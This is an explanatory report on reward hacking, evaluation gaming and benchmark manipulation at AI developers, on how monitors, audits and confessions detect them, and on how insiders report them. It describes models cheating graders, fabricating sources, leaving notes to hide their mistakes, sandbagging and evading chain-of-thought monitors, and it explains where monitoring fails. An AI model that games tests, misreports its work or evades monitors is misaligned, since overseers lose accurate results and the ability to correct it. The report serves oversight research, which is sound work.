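# Internal reporting of evaluation gaming and reward hacking at AI developers

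## What are evaluation gaming and reward hacking, and why are insiders the first to see them?

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluation gaming means getting a result on such a test that the model's real ability does not support. The model may do this, or the people who run the test or publish its result may. A grader (a program, a person or another model) decides whether each answer counts as correct. A benchmark is a fixed and usually public set of test tasks for comparing models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as test data plus a metric, which together represent some wider task or ability. Gaming is possible because the metric measures that ability imperfectly.

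Important decisions depend on these numbers. Developers publish them in system cards, the reports that accompany a model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards. They also use them to apply their safety frameworks, the written policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Governments have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine whether a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk.

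### How a score parts from the ability

Much of the training of current models uses reward. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training uses only the score, so if the grader rewards something the designers did not want, training strengthens that instead. A model is reward hacking when it obtains reward, or a passing score, through a flaw in the grader or the task, without doing what the designers meant the task to require. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way.

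*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a clear case of reward hacking. The researchers were training a model to write critiques, and they rewarded it for recall, the share of a human critic's points that also appeared in the model's critique. If the human made three points, a model that makes three good points of its own may match two of them and score 67%, while a model that makes forty points, most of them worthless, may match all three and score 100%. Their model learned to write far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises surplus points, but after longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the reward for the critiques rose again while the reward for the final result fell.

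The grader in training is often a reward model, which has learned to imitate human preferences from a limited sample. It makes errors, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) explains that training amplifies them because the model being trained is optimized only for the reward model's score.

Evaluations have the same weakness as training. As CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST) describes the contrast, the tester wants the model to "fix the fault in this program", but the grader checks whether the program passes certain tests. Models may also bring habits from training into evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant that its developer trained further by reward. The comparison covers one pair of models under one protocol, and the survey presents it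 as only suggestive.

### Three ways to a misleading score

In the simplest case, the model exploits the grader and nobody at the developer has done anything wrong. CAISI gave OpenAI's o4-mini a program in which an assertion, a line that halts the program when some condition fails, was triggering when it should not. The task description suggested removing duplicate entries from the data. The model instead disabled the assertion, and the tests passed. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this grader gaming and distinguish it from solution contamination, where a model finds the answer, for instance in a walkthrough published online. They found successful cheating of one of these kinds in 0.1% to 4.8% of runs in CAISI's past test records, depending on the benchmark and the method. They present these figures as lower bounds, and failed attempts were much more common.

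People can also mislead with a model that never cheats. If a team trains twenty variants of a model, each with an expected score of 70% on a test where luck moves a score by about two points (one standard deviation), the best of the twenty will score nearly 74% on average. If the team publishes that score without mentioning the other nineteen, the figure is accurate but misleading. The 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 involved choices of this kind. Another method is to train the model on the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to take first place, assuming that training on a task makes the model rank first on it. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 competing models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranked by average score and 22 if it ranked by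 how often a model beats its rivals. The ranking rule, which few readers of a leaderboard notice, therefore makes a considerable difference to how hard manipulation is.

In the remaining case, a model cheats and people keep quiet about it. For example, suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark, and a reviewer finds that in 40 of those 400 runs it copied the answer from a file the test's builders had carelessly left accessible. The score is 72% if those 40 runs count as failures, 78% if they are excluded (360 of 460), and 80% if they count as successes. The team knows all this and announces 80% without mentioning the copying, so it is deceiving people about the model's reward hacking. This report uses "result manipulation" for what people do here and in the case of the twenty variants, which is to make a result look better or worse than a fair test would show.

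A tester's review habits matter because they affect what it knows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). Every model AISI examined for such behaviour had attempted to cheat. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, and the word has the same meaning here.

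### Scores that are too low

For a dangerous capability, such as help with a biological weapon, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. A model that stays below the threshold in a safety framework needs fewer safeguards and reaches customers sooner. A developer that wanted a low score could get one without falsifying anything, by allowing the model few attempts or poor tools, or by leaving on the filters that block dangerous answers. When AISI wants to measure a model's underlying cyber capabilities, it has the developer's cyber filters switched off, because a test with them on would partly measure the filters.

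The model itself can also underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues use the word for models that people have programmed to do badly on tests. AISI has found that models can sometimes sandbag when a prompt tells them to, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). It is much harder to establish whether a model does so unasked. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, investigated this for GPT-5. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it judged strategic underperformance unlikely, based on an automated review of the model's reasoning. Its confidence that the results were not misleading also depended on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist.

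OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi noted a slight drop on some biology tests and wondered about sandbagging, but acknowledged that the worry was a general one and owed little to those scores. An outsider could neither confirm this suspicion nor rule it out from the published scores alone.

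### One model, three results

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. The evaluation measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this metric, which does not measure how long the model itself works.

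METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, in a suite that METR (2026) had enlarged to 228 tasks that January, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale the curve has the form

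p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, and b a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because at t = h the chance is one half.

Before fitting the curve, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same test software. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass unseen. In another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under each possible treatment of such runs:

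| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Every row covers the same model and the same runs. The top figure amounts to a day and a half of work, and the bottom one, nearly 24 times as large, to almost seven working weeks. That gap is much larger than the method's usual error, which METR (2026) had earlier put at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models.

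The same choice moved the invented benchmark only from 72% to 80% because reclassifying a tenth of the passes cannot change a percentage of a fixed set of tasks by much. A time horizon can swing further because it is a point on a fitted curve, and the longest tasks determine where the far end of that curve lies. If the model is credited with those tasks, the curve may not fall to one half until well past the lengths the suite can measure, and METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable. Discarding the runs does not fix the estimate, since it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

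People also decide which runs count as disputed. METR flags suspect runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then settle the scoring. In this case, METR published every version of the estimate and called none of them robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. If a company had published "over 270 hours" without the scoring rule, readers could not have worked out the 11.3 figure.

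### What only insiders see

Outsiders do catch some gaming. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults, discovered that models were looking up the eventual fix in the project's own history. They could see this because they had the transcripts, which are the stored records of a model's runs. A transcript contains the model's messages, its tool calls and, if the tester keeps it, its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. When a developer runs its own tests, the transcripts normally stay inside the company, as do the alerts from its monitors, the programs or models that read transcripts and flag suspect behaviour for review. Even a government tester may not get the full record. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Asking the model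 is a poor substitute for reading the transcript, since the models AISI questioned described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A published score does not show how many variants a team tried or what data the model was trained on. Leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can hardly verify how much a model was trained on the test used to score it, as Gordienko and colleagues observe. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out why models look for leaked answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then in the wider file system. Gui believes the models learned this in training environments where the answer did leak. That explanation is plausible, and people with access to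 the training environments are best placed to check it.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that developers have internal models more powerful than their public ones. Because nobody outside has used these models, the developers' own staff will usually be the first to see one misbehave.

Discussions about what to publish are the most closed. METR is an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its records. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. By METR's account the review changed none of its conclusions, though OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review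 and edit before METR signed off. METR disclosed these terms itself, but a company that publishes tests of its own models need not disclose how it reviewed or edited the results.

Insiders do not see everything either. An engineer who reads transcripts may never learn how the marketing team used the score, and the person who wrote the announcement may not have read any transcripts.

### From bug report to whistleblowing

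An insider can respond to such knowledge in several ways, and companies and courts treat these responses very differently. The earlier example of the 40 runs in which the model copied the answer can illustrate them.

A bug report would tell the test's maintainers that the answer file is exposed so that they can remove it. It would not accuse anyone. Most reports of reward hacking are probably like this, and much of the repair work happens in public. For example, the developers of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, released a new version and explained which loopholes they had closed.

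If the model had broken into another machine to fetch the answer, the engineer would write an incident report, which describes an event that did harm or could have, including its timing, its cause and the response. AISI published one after its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, an anonymity network. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 led to several more reports.

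If a manager knows about the 40 runs and still tells the team to announce 80%, a complaint about that instruction is an internal report of misconduct. Like any internal report, it passes a concern to someone inside the company who has authority to act on it, but it concerns a person's conduct, and that person may be the writer's own superior. The writer therefore risks retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for making the report.

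Whistleblowing here means reporting a matter to an outside body, such as a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper, without the company's permission. OpenAI's sharing of internal incidents with METR is not whistleblowing, because the company chose to share them. A report is a protected disclosure when the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Whether a report is protected depends on the statute, the recipient and what the report alleges, regardless of what its author calls it.

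The same transcript can support any of these reports, and an employee may well start with the mildest, a bug report. The risk is that the bug gets fully fixed, with the answer file removed by the afternoon, while the 80% claim stays in the announcement.

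## How do people inside a developer find out that a model is gaming its tests?

An employee can report gaming only after somebody has noticed it. In the example of the 40 copied answers, a reviewer noticed it by reading the runs. Gaming often goes unnoticed because training and testing produce far more transcripts than a developer's staff could read, and a run in which the model fooled its grader looks like any other success in the results. Developers therefore combine reading by hand with statistical checks and automated monitors. Some researchers also examine the model's internal workings or train it to report its own shortcuts.

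### Reading runs and testing the tests

The main advantage of reading transcripts by hand is that a person who knows what a task's designers wanted can spot a shortcut nobody had thought to look for. Manual review can also reveal flaws in work that passes automated tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) found that when an AI agent attempted a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. Much of that gap may have been due to unfinished or untidy work rather than gaming, but the automated tests could not distinguish either from a proper solution.

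Whether a reviewer notices gaming can depend on which part of the transcript they read. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new framework for publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes one in which a model was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. It used an exposed API key (a credential that lets a program into a service) without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. In another case, an agent correctly named lakes larger than five million square metres but could not supply the web citation that the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A grader with a list of lakes would have marked the answer right, and a reader would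 have seen a source beside it. A reviewer would have to follow the tool calls to discover that the source was the model's own upload.

A model's account of its own work can be false too. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*, OpenAI found many cases during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model left instructions in its task summaries for later instances on how to conceal its mistakes. A reviewer who reads such a summary to save time may therefore be reading the least reliable part of the record. OpenAI chose the six incidents as useful evidence of how misbehaviour arises and where safeguards fail, so they show that these things happen but not how often.

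During training, a sudden jump in the pass rate can show engineers where to look, which makes reading faster. Suppose a model has passed 5% of a group of tasks for a week and passes 60% the next day. It may have learned a real skill, or it may have found an exploit, which training then quickly makes more common. An engineer can usually tell which by reading twenty of the new passes. This method fails when the exploit raises the score only a little. In the invented benchmark example, the 40 copied answers added only eight points, which a team might well expect from a new model anyway.

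Developers have a further reason to catch exploits early, because a model that learns to hack its graders may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to hack graders, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to hack, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests for different kinds of misbehaviour, such as pretending to share its developer's aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Because they had planted the knowledge and picked the environments, this figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary models would do the same. But developers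 do use their models to write internal tools, and a detector written by a model that hacks its graders may have faults that help the model.

Held-out tests compare a model's score on familiar tasks with its score on tasks it could not have seen, or with its score when a shortcut is blocked. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some of them looking up benchmark answers online. According to NIST, performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Such a drop is only a rough measure of how much the score depended on the shortcut, because a blocked site may also contain material that a model could use honestly. Held-out tasks also don't expose a weakness they share with the familiar ones. For example, if the grader accepts any program that passes its tests, a model that disables the failing check will score just as well on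 tasks it has never seen.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which a pass is evidence of cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. Those rates do not apply to ordinary tasks, which have an honest solution that a good model will often find. The method is better suited to comparing models, or successive versions of one model, than to estimating how much of a published score comes from cheating.

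Staff can also audit tasks and graders before any model runs them, for example by submitting empty or absurd answers to see whether they pass, or by searching the test environment for exposed solutions. NIST defines a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, which simplifies the audit because staff need not decide whether the model broke a written rule or should have known better. The task's wording is still worth checking, because METR believes that prompts and instructions can affect how much cheating a tester observes. An audit finds only the loopholes that the auditors can imagine, and a model that attempts similar tasks thousands of times in training has many more chances to find others.

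### What monitors catch

A monitor can check every run, which no team of human readers could do. The monitor is typically a language model that scores each transcript, and a person reads those that score above some threshold. Seeing the chain of thought helps the monitor a great deal. For example, a tool call that opens a file may look harmless until the monitor reads, one line earlier, that the model being tested expected the file to contain the answers.

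OpenAI applies this kind of monitoring to all internal runs in which GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, uses tools. The monitors page staff who can stop the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tightened its controls after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

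For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR examined the monitoring systems of several developers. It found that the systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because current models do much of their planning in the chain of thought, where a monitor can read it, METR concluded that they would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

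This advantage lasts only while the model writes down what it is doing. If training punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave out the reasoning and keep the behaviour. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

### How common is gaming?

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how those companies use them. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their users or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. METR's accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's capability evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

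These 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often models cheat. METR chose its eighteen as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may reflect how much detail each company publishes as much as how its models behave. METR's test runs do allow an estimate. In runs that appeared to succeed on tasks that take humans more than eight hours, agents cheated at least 16% of the time, according to a figure quoted from METR's report.

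That share is well above the 0.1% to 4.8% that Hamin and Edelman found in CAISI's past records, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including the many that failed. METR's is a share of apparent successes on long tasks, where an honest solution is hardest to reach and a shortcut most useful. OpenAI reported that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks taken from its employees' everyday work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That is one task in 400, which is a lot for a company whose staff use the model all day, but the figure includes actions other than gaming, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

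In 25 of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not appear in the catalogue, and METR concedes that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

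METR had a model, Claude Opus 4.7, place each incident within its severity tier. Nearly half the incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, and seven of those concerned Opus 4.7 itself. A model may judge a related model leniently or miss the same problems. METR's scores aren't necessarily skewed, but grading the incidents again with another developer's model would be an easy check. A company that monitors its models with related models could use the same check.

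### Too many flags

Even a good monitor can give its reviewers mostly false flags when misbehaviour is rare. As an illustration, suppose a developer has 100,000 runs, of which 1,000 (1%) contain serious gaming. Its monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest runs. The reviewers then receive 900 real flags and 4,950 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags are real.

In general, if g is the share of runs with gaming, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then

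share of flags that are real = cg / (cg + f(1 − g))

When gaming is rare, g is small and 1 − g is close to one, so false alarms outnumber correct detections unless f is also very small. In the next table, the catch rate stays at 90% and one other number changes at a time.

| Runs with gaming | Honest runs wrongly flagged | Flags per 100,000 runs | Real flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5,850 | 900 | 15% |
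| 0.25% | 5% | about 5,210 | 225 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,395 | 900 | 65% |

The second row uses a rate similar to the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few real cases, 24 of every 25 flags are false.

At ten minutes a flag, the reviewer in the first row would need 975 hours, or about 24 working weeks, to check every flag. Someone who dismissed them all unread would be right 85% of the time. False alarms also tend to look alike, because the same harmless habit of the model triggers the monitor repeatedly. After fifty such flags, a reviewer closes the next one at a glance, even if it is a real case that resembles the harmless ones. Reviewers rarely learn of these mistakes, since hardly anyone reopens a closed flag, but they notice immediately when a false flag has taken up their time. If a monitor flags 90% of the gaming and reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of those real flags,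 the monitor and reviewers together catch only 60%.

Making the monitor stricter about what it flags reduces false alarms, but it normally misses more real cases too. If false alarms fall to 0.5% but the catch rate falls to 60%, slightly over half the flags are real and 400 of the 1,000 gamed runs never reach a person. Grouping similar flags works better where many runs use the same exploit, because one careful decision then settles hundreds of flags. Planting known cases of gaming among the flags would show how many of them reviewers dismiss.

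The cases the monitor misses are harder to find. In the first row, the monitor leaves 94,150 runs unflagged, and 100 of them contain gaming. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged runs at random would find about one case on average, and could easily find none.

### When the reasoning reveals less

All these figures assume a fixed catch rate, but OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability, one of the main things its monitors rely on, had weakened with GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include such information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes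 evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card as reporting decreases in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. OpenAI saw no evidence, however, that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

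The decline makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but the number of real flags would also have halved if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's incidents and only 45% of Astra's. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that detection fell that far. Its monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and Astra also did better on its other alignment tests. Astra's behaviour probably did improve, but the flags alone cannot show by how much.

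METR had anticipated the problem in June. It took GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating as a mildly good sign, because a developer that can catch and report crude misbehaviour might also catch worse. It added that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less overt cheating, since they might have learned to evade detection. Apollo Research, another outside tester, faced the same ambiguity when it found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without writing that down.

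OpenAI now uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in which a model considers how its developer will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to show, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that its measurements cover only metagaming that a model puts into words.

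Future models may be designed in ways that further reduce how much of their reasoning they write down. METR's confidence in monitoring rested partly on technical information, gathered in early 2026 before Astra's release, that none of the four companies' most capable models could reason through many steps without writing them down. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more alarmed by the precedent than by the design's effect on Astra, because other companies might take the technique further until the reasoning became wholly opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead efforts towards an industry standard on monitorability.

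### Looking inside the model, and asking it

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Interpretability research offers one, by looking for meaningful patterns in the numbers a network computes as it runs. It could in principle reveal that a model is attending to the grader even when the text doesn't mention one.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. This suggests that an insider's access helps a great deal, though the success wasn't due to interpretability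 alone, because the training data helped too. The teams also had an advantage over an engineer whose model appears successful, because they knew there was something to find.

Training data can also show where a model learned a behaviour. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run classifiers over this data to determine how often similar behaviour occurred in training. Such a search might confirm or refute Gui's suspicion about where models learned to look for leaked answers.

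OpenAI has also tried training models to report their own shortcuts. In its "confessions" method, the model first gives an answer, which a grader scores on correctness, style, safety and other qualities. The model then writes a confession saying whether it followed the instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty, and that nothing in the confession reduces the reward for the answer. A model that hacked a test and admits it therefore keeps the reward for the hack and earns a second one for the admission. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers' comparison of the method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

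This removes the model's incentive to hide misbehavior. If an admission lowered the reward for the answer, training would teach the model to admit less. The researchers also argue that models are less likely to hack a reward for honesty alone than the ordinary task reward. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the task set word counts for a model's sentences. The model added numbers such as "(12)" to its sentences without counting, and the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had not met the word counts.

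eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that, in stress tests OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess about 4.4% of the time on average. As worded, this is a share of all runs, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For instance, if the model had misbehaved in half the runs, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. In some hacking tests, the model confessed to the violation nearly 90% of the time.

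The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained became better at fooling the grader with its answers, while its confessions became more accurate. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), the OpenAI researchers whose comparison Willison quotes, have since published a first comparison of confessions with chain-of-thought monitoring, which they describe as preliminary.

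Confessions reveal misbehaviour after it happens but do not prevent it. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the main results of OpenAI's original paper in a limited form, using a much smaller model of about eight billion parameters. The model stayed honest under instructions that put pressure on it, except for an explicit jailbreak, a prompt written to override the model's training. Its honesty relied heavily on its ability to check its own work, as OpenAI had also found. If a model cannot detect an error in its program, it cannot confess it, so the developer still needs a good grader or a person who reads the code to catch such errors.

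## How has manipulation of benchmark results by people come to light?

In the cases that have become public, the evidence has mostly come from outsiders who checked a company's claims, or from insiders who spoke to the public rather than to their managers. Monitoring a model's behavior doesn't show how a team decided which version to enter on a leaderboard or which score to announce.

### Llama 4

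On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models that anyone could download, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement highlighted Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers found in the fine print of Meta's documentation that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, "optimized for conversationality". Developers could not download that version.

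Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and announced changes to its policies. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, did not dispute the facts and replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule specifically forbade submitting such a model. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", but readers could not tell from the entry that the result did not apply to the public model. By 12 April the standard Maverick was also on the leaderboard, in 32nd place, though The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

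The more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, which soon spread to Reddit. The writer claimed to work on Llama 4. According to VentureBeat, which called the post unverified, the writer said that after the model did badly in internal tests, company leadership suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stage of training to produce a presentable result. In the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer also claimed to have resigned over the practice and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. No one has publicly confirmed who wrote the post. Even if the writer did work at Meta, the alleged suggestion by management doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

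Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets, calling the claim "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality that users had noticed on implementations that still needed stabilising. According to a press extract in Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, many outside testers could not reproduce Meta's benchmark results, and some suspected that Meta had tested different models from the ones it released. Implementation problems could explain some of these failures. A failed replication cannot establish the cause, because a badly configured copy of the right model would also score below the published figure.

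Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was the first named insider to address the matter, in an interview with the *Financial Times* that other outlets reported in January 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes beyond Meta's acknowledgement of one tuned version on one leaderboard. It does not support the anonymous claim about test sets, because a team can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

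LeCun was further from the work on Llama 4 than his title suggests. He had been chief AI scientist for FAIR, Meta's fundamental research team, according to the author note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), but a separate generative AI organisation built Llama 4. By his own account, he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama. He had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to form a startup, according to Ngo's *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* (2026), and he regarded the technology behind Llama as a dead end. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes his quarrel with the company's new AI leadership in the same interview. He was senior enough to have heard what happened from the people responsible, and his statement is probably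 true in outline, but he was not describing his own work and offered no documents.

Later accounts have treated the matter as more settled than it is. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta "later admitted" to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas, but Gabriel admitted to much less in the published statement. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) was still printing Meta's denial that it had trained on test sets, and nobody has publicly produced evidence that disproves the denial.

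### The best of 27

Some weeks after the release, a group led by researchers at Cohere, an AI developer that competes with Meta, published a study of the leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It drew on two million votes, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, with most of the data coming from public sources. To find models that companies were testing privately, the researchers also crawled about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, recording which models took part and how they answered questions about their identity.

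The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. A model's statement about who made it can be wrong, so the attribution of any single variant is less certain than the overall pattern. LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as it had many other providers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In its detailed written reply to the study, LMArena disputed several numbers but not the 27.

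Private testing matters because of what a company can do with the results. LMArena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs. If a company enters several variants and publishes only the winner, the votes for that winner are biased in its favor, because a lucky run of votes is part of the reason the company chose it.

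The earlier example of twenty equally good variants is one case of a general formula. If chance scatters the variants' measured scores around a common mean μ, following a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best of n variants is

E(best of n) = μ + c(n) × σ

where c(n) depends only on the number of variants:

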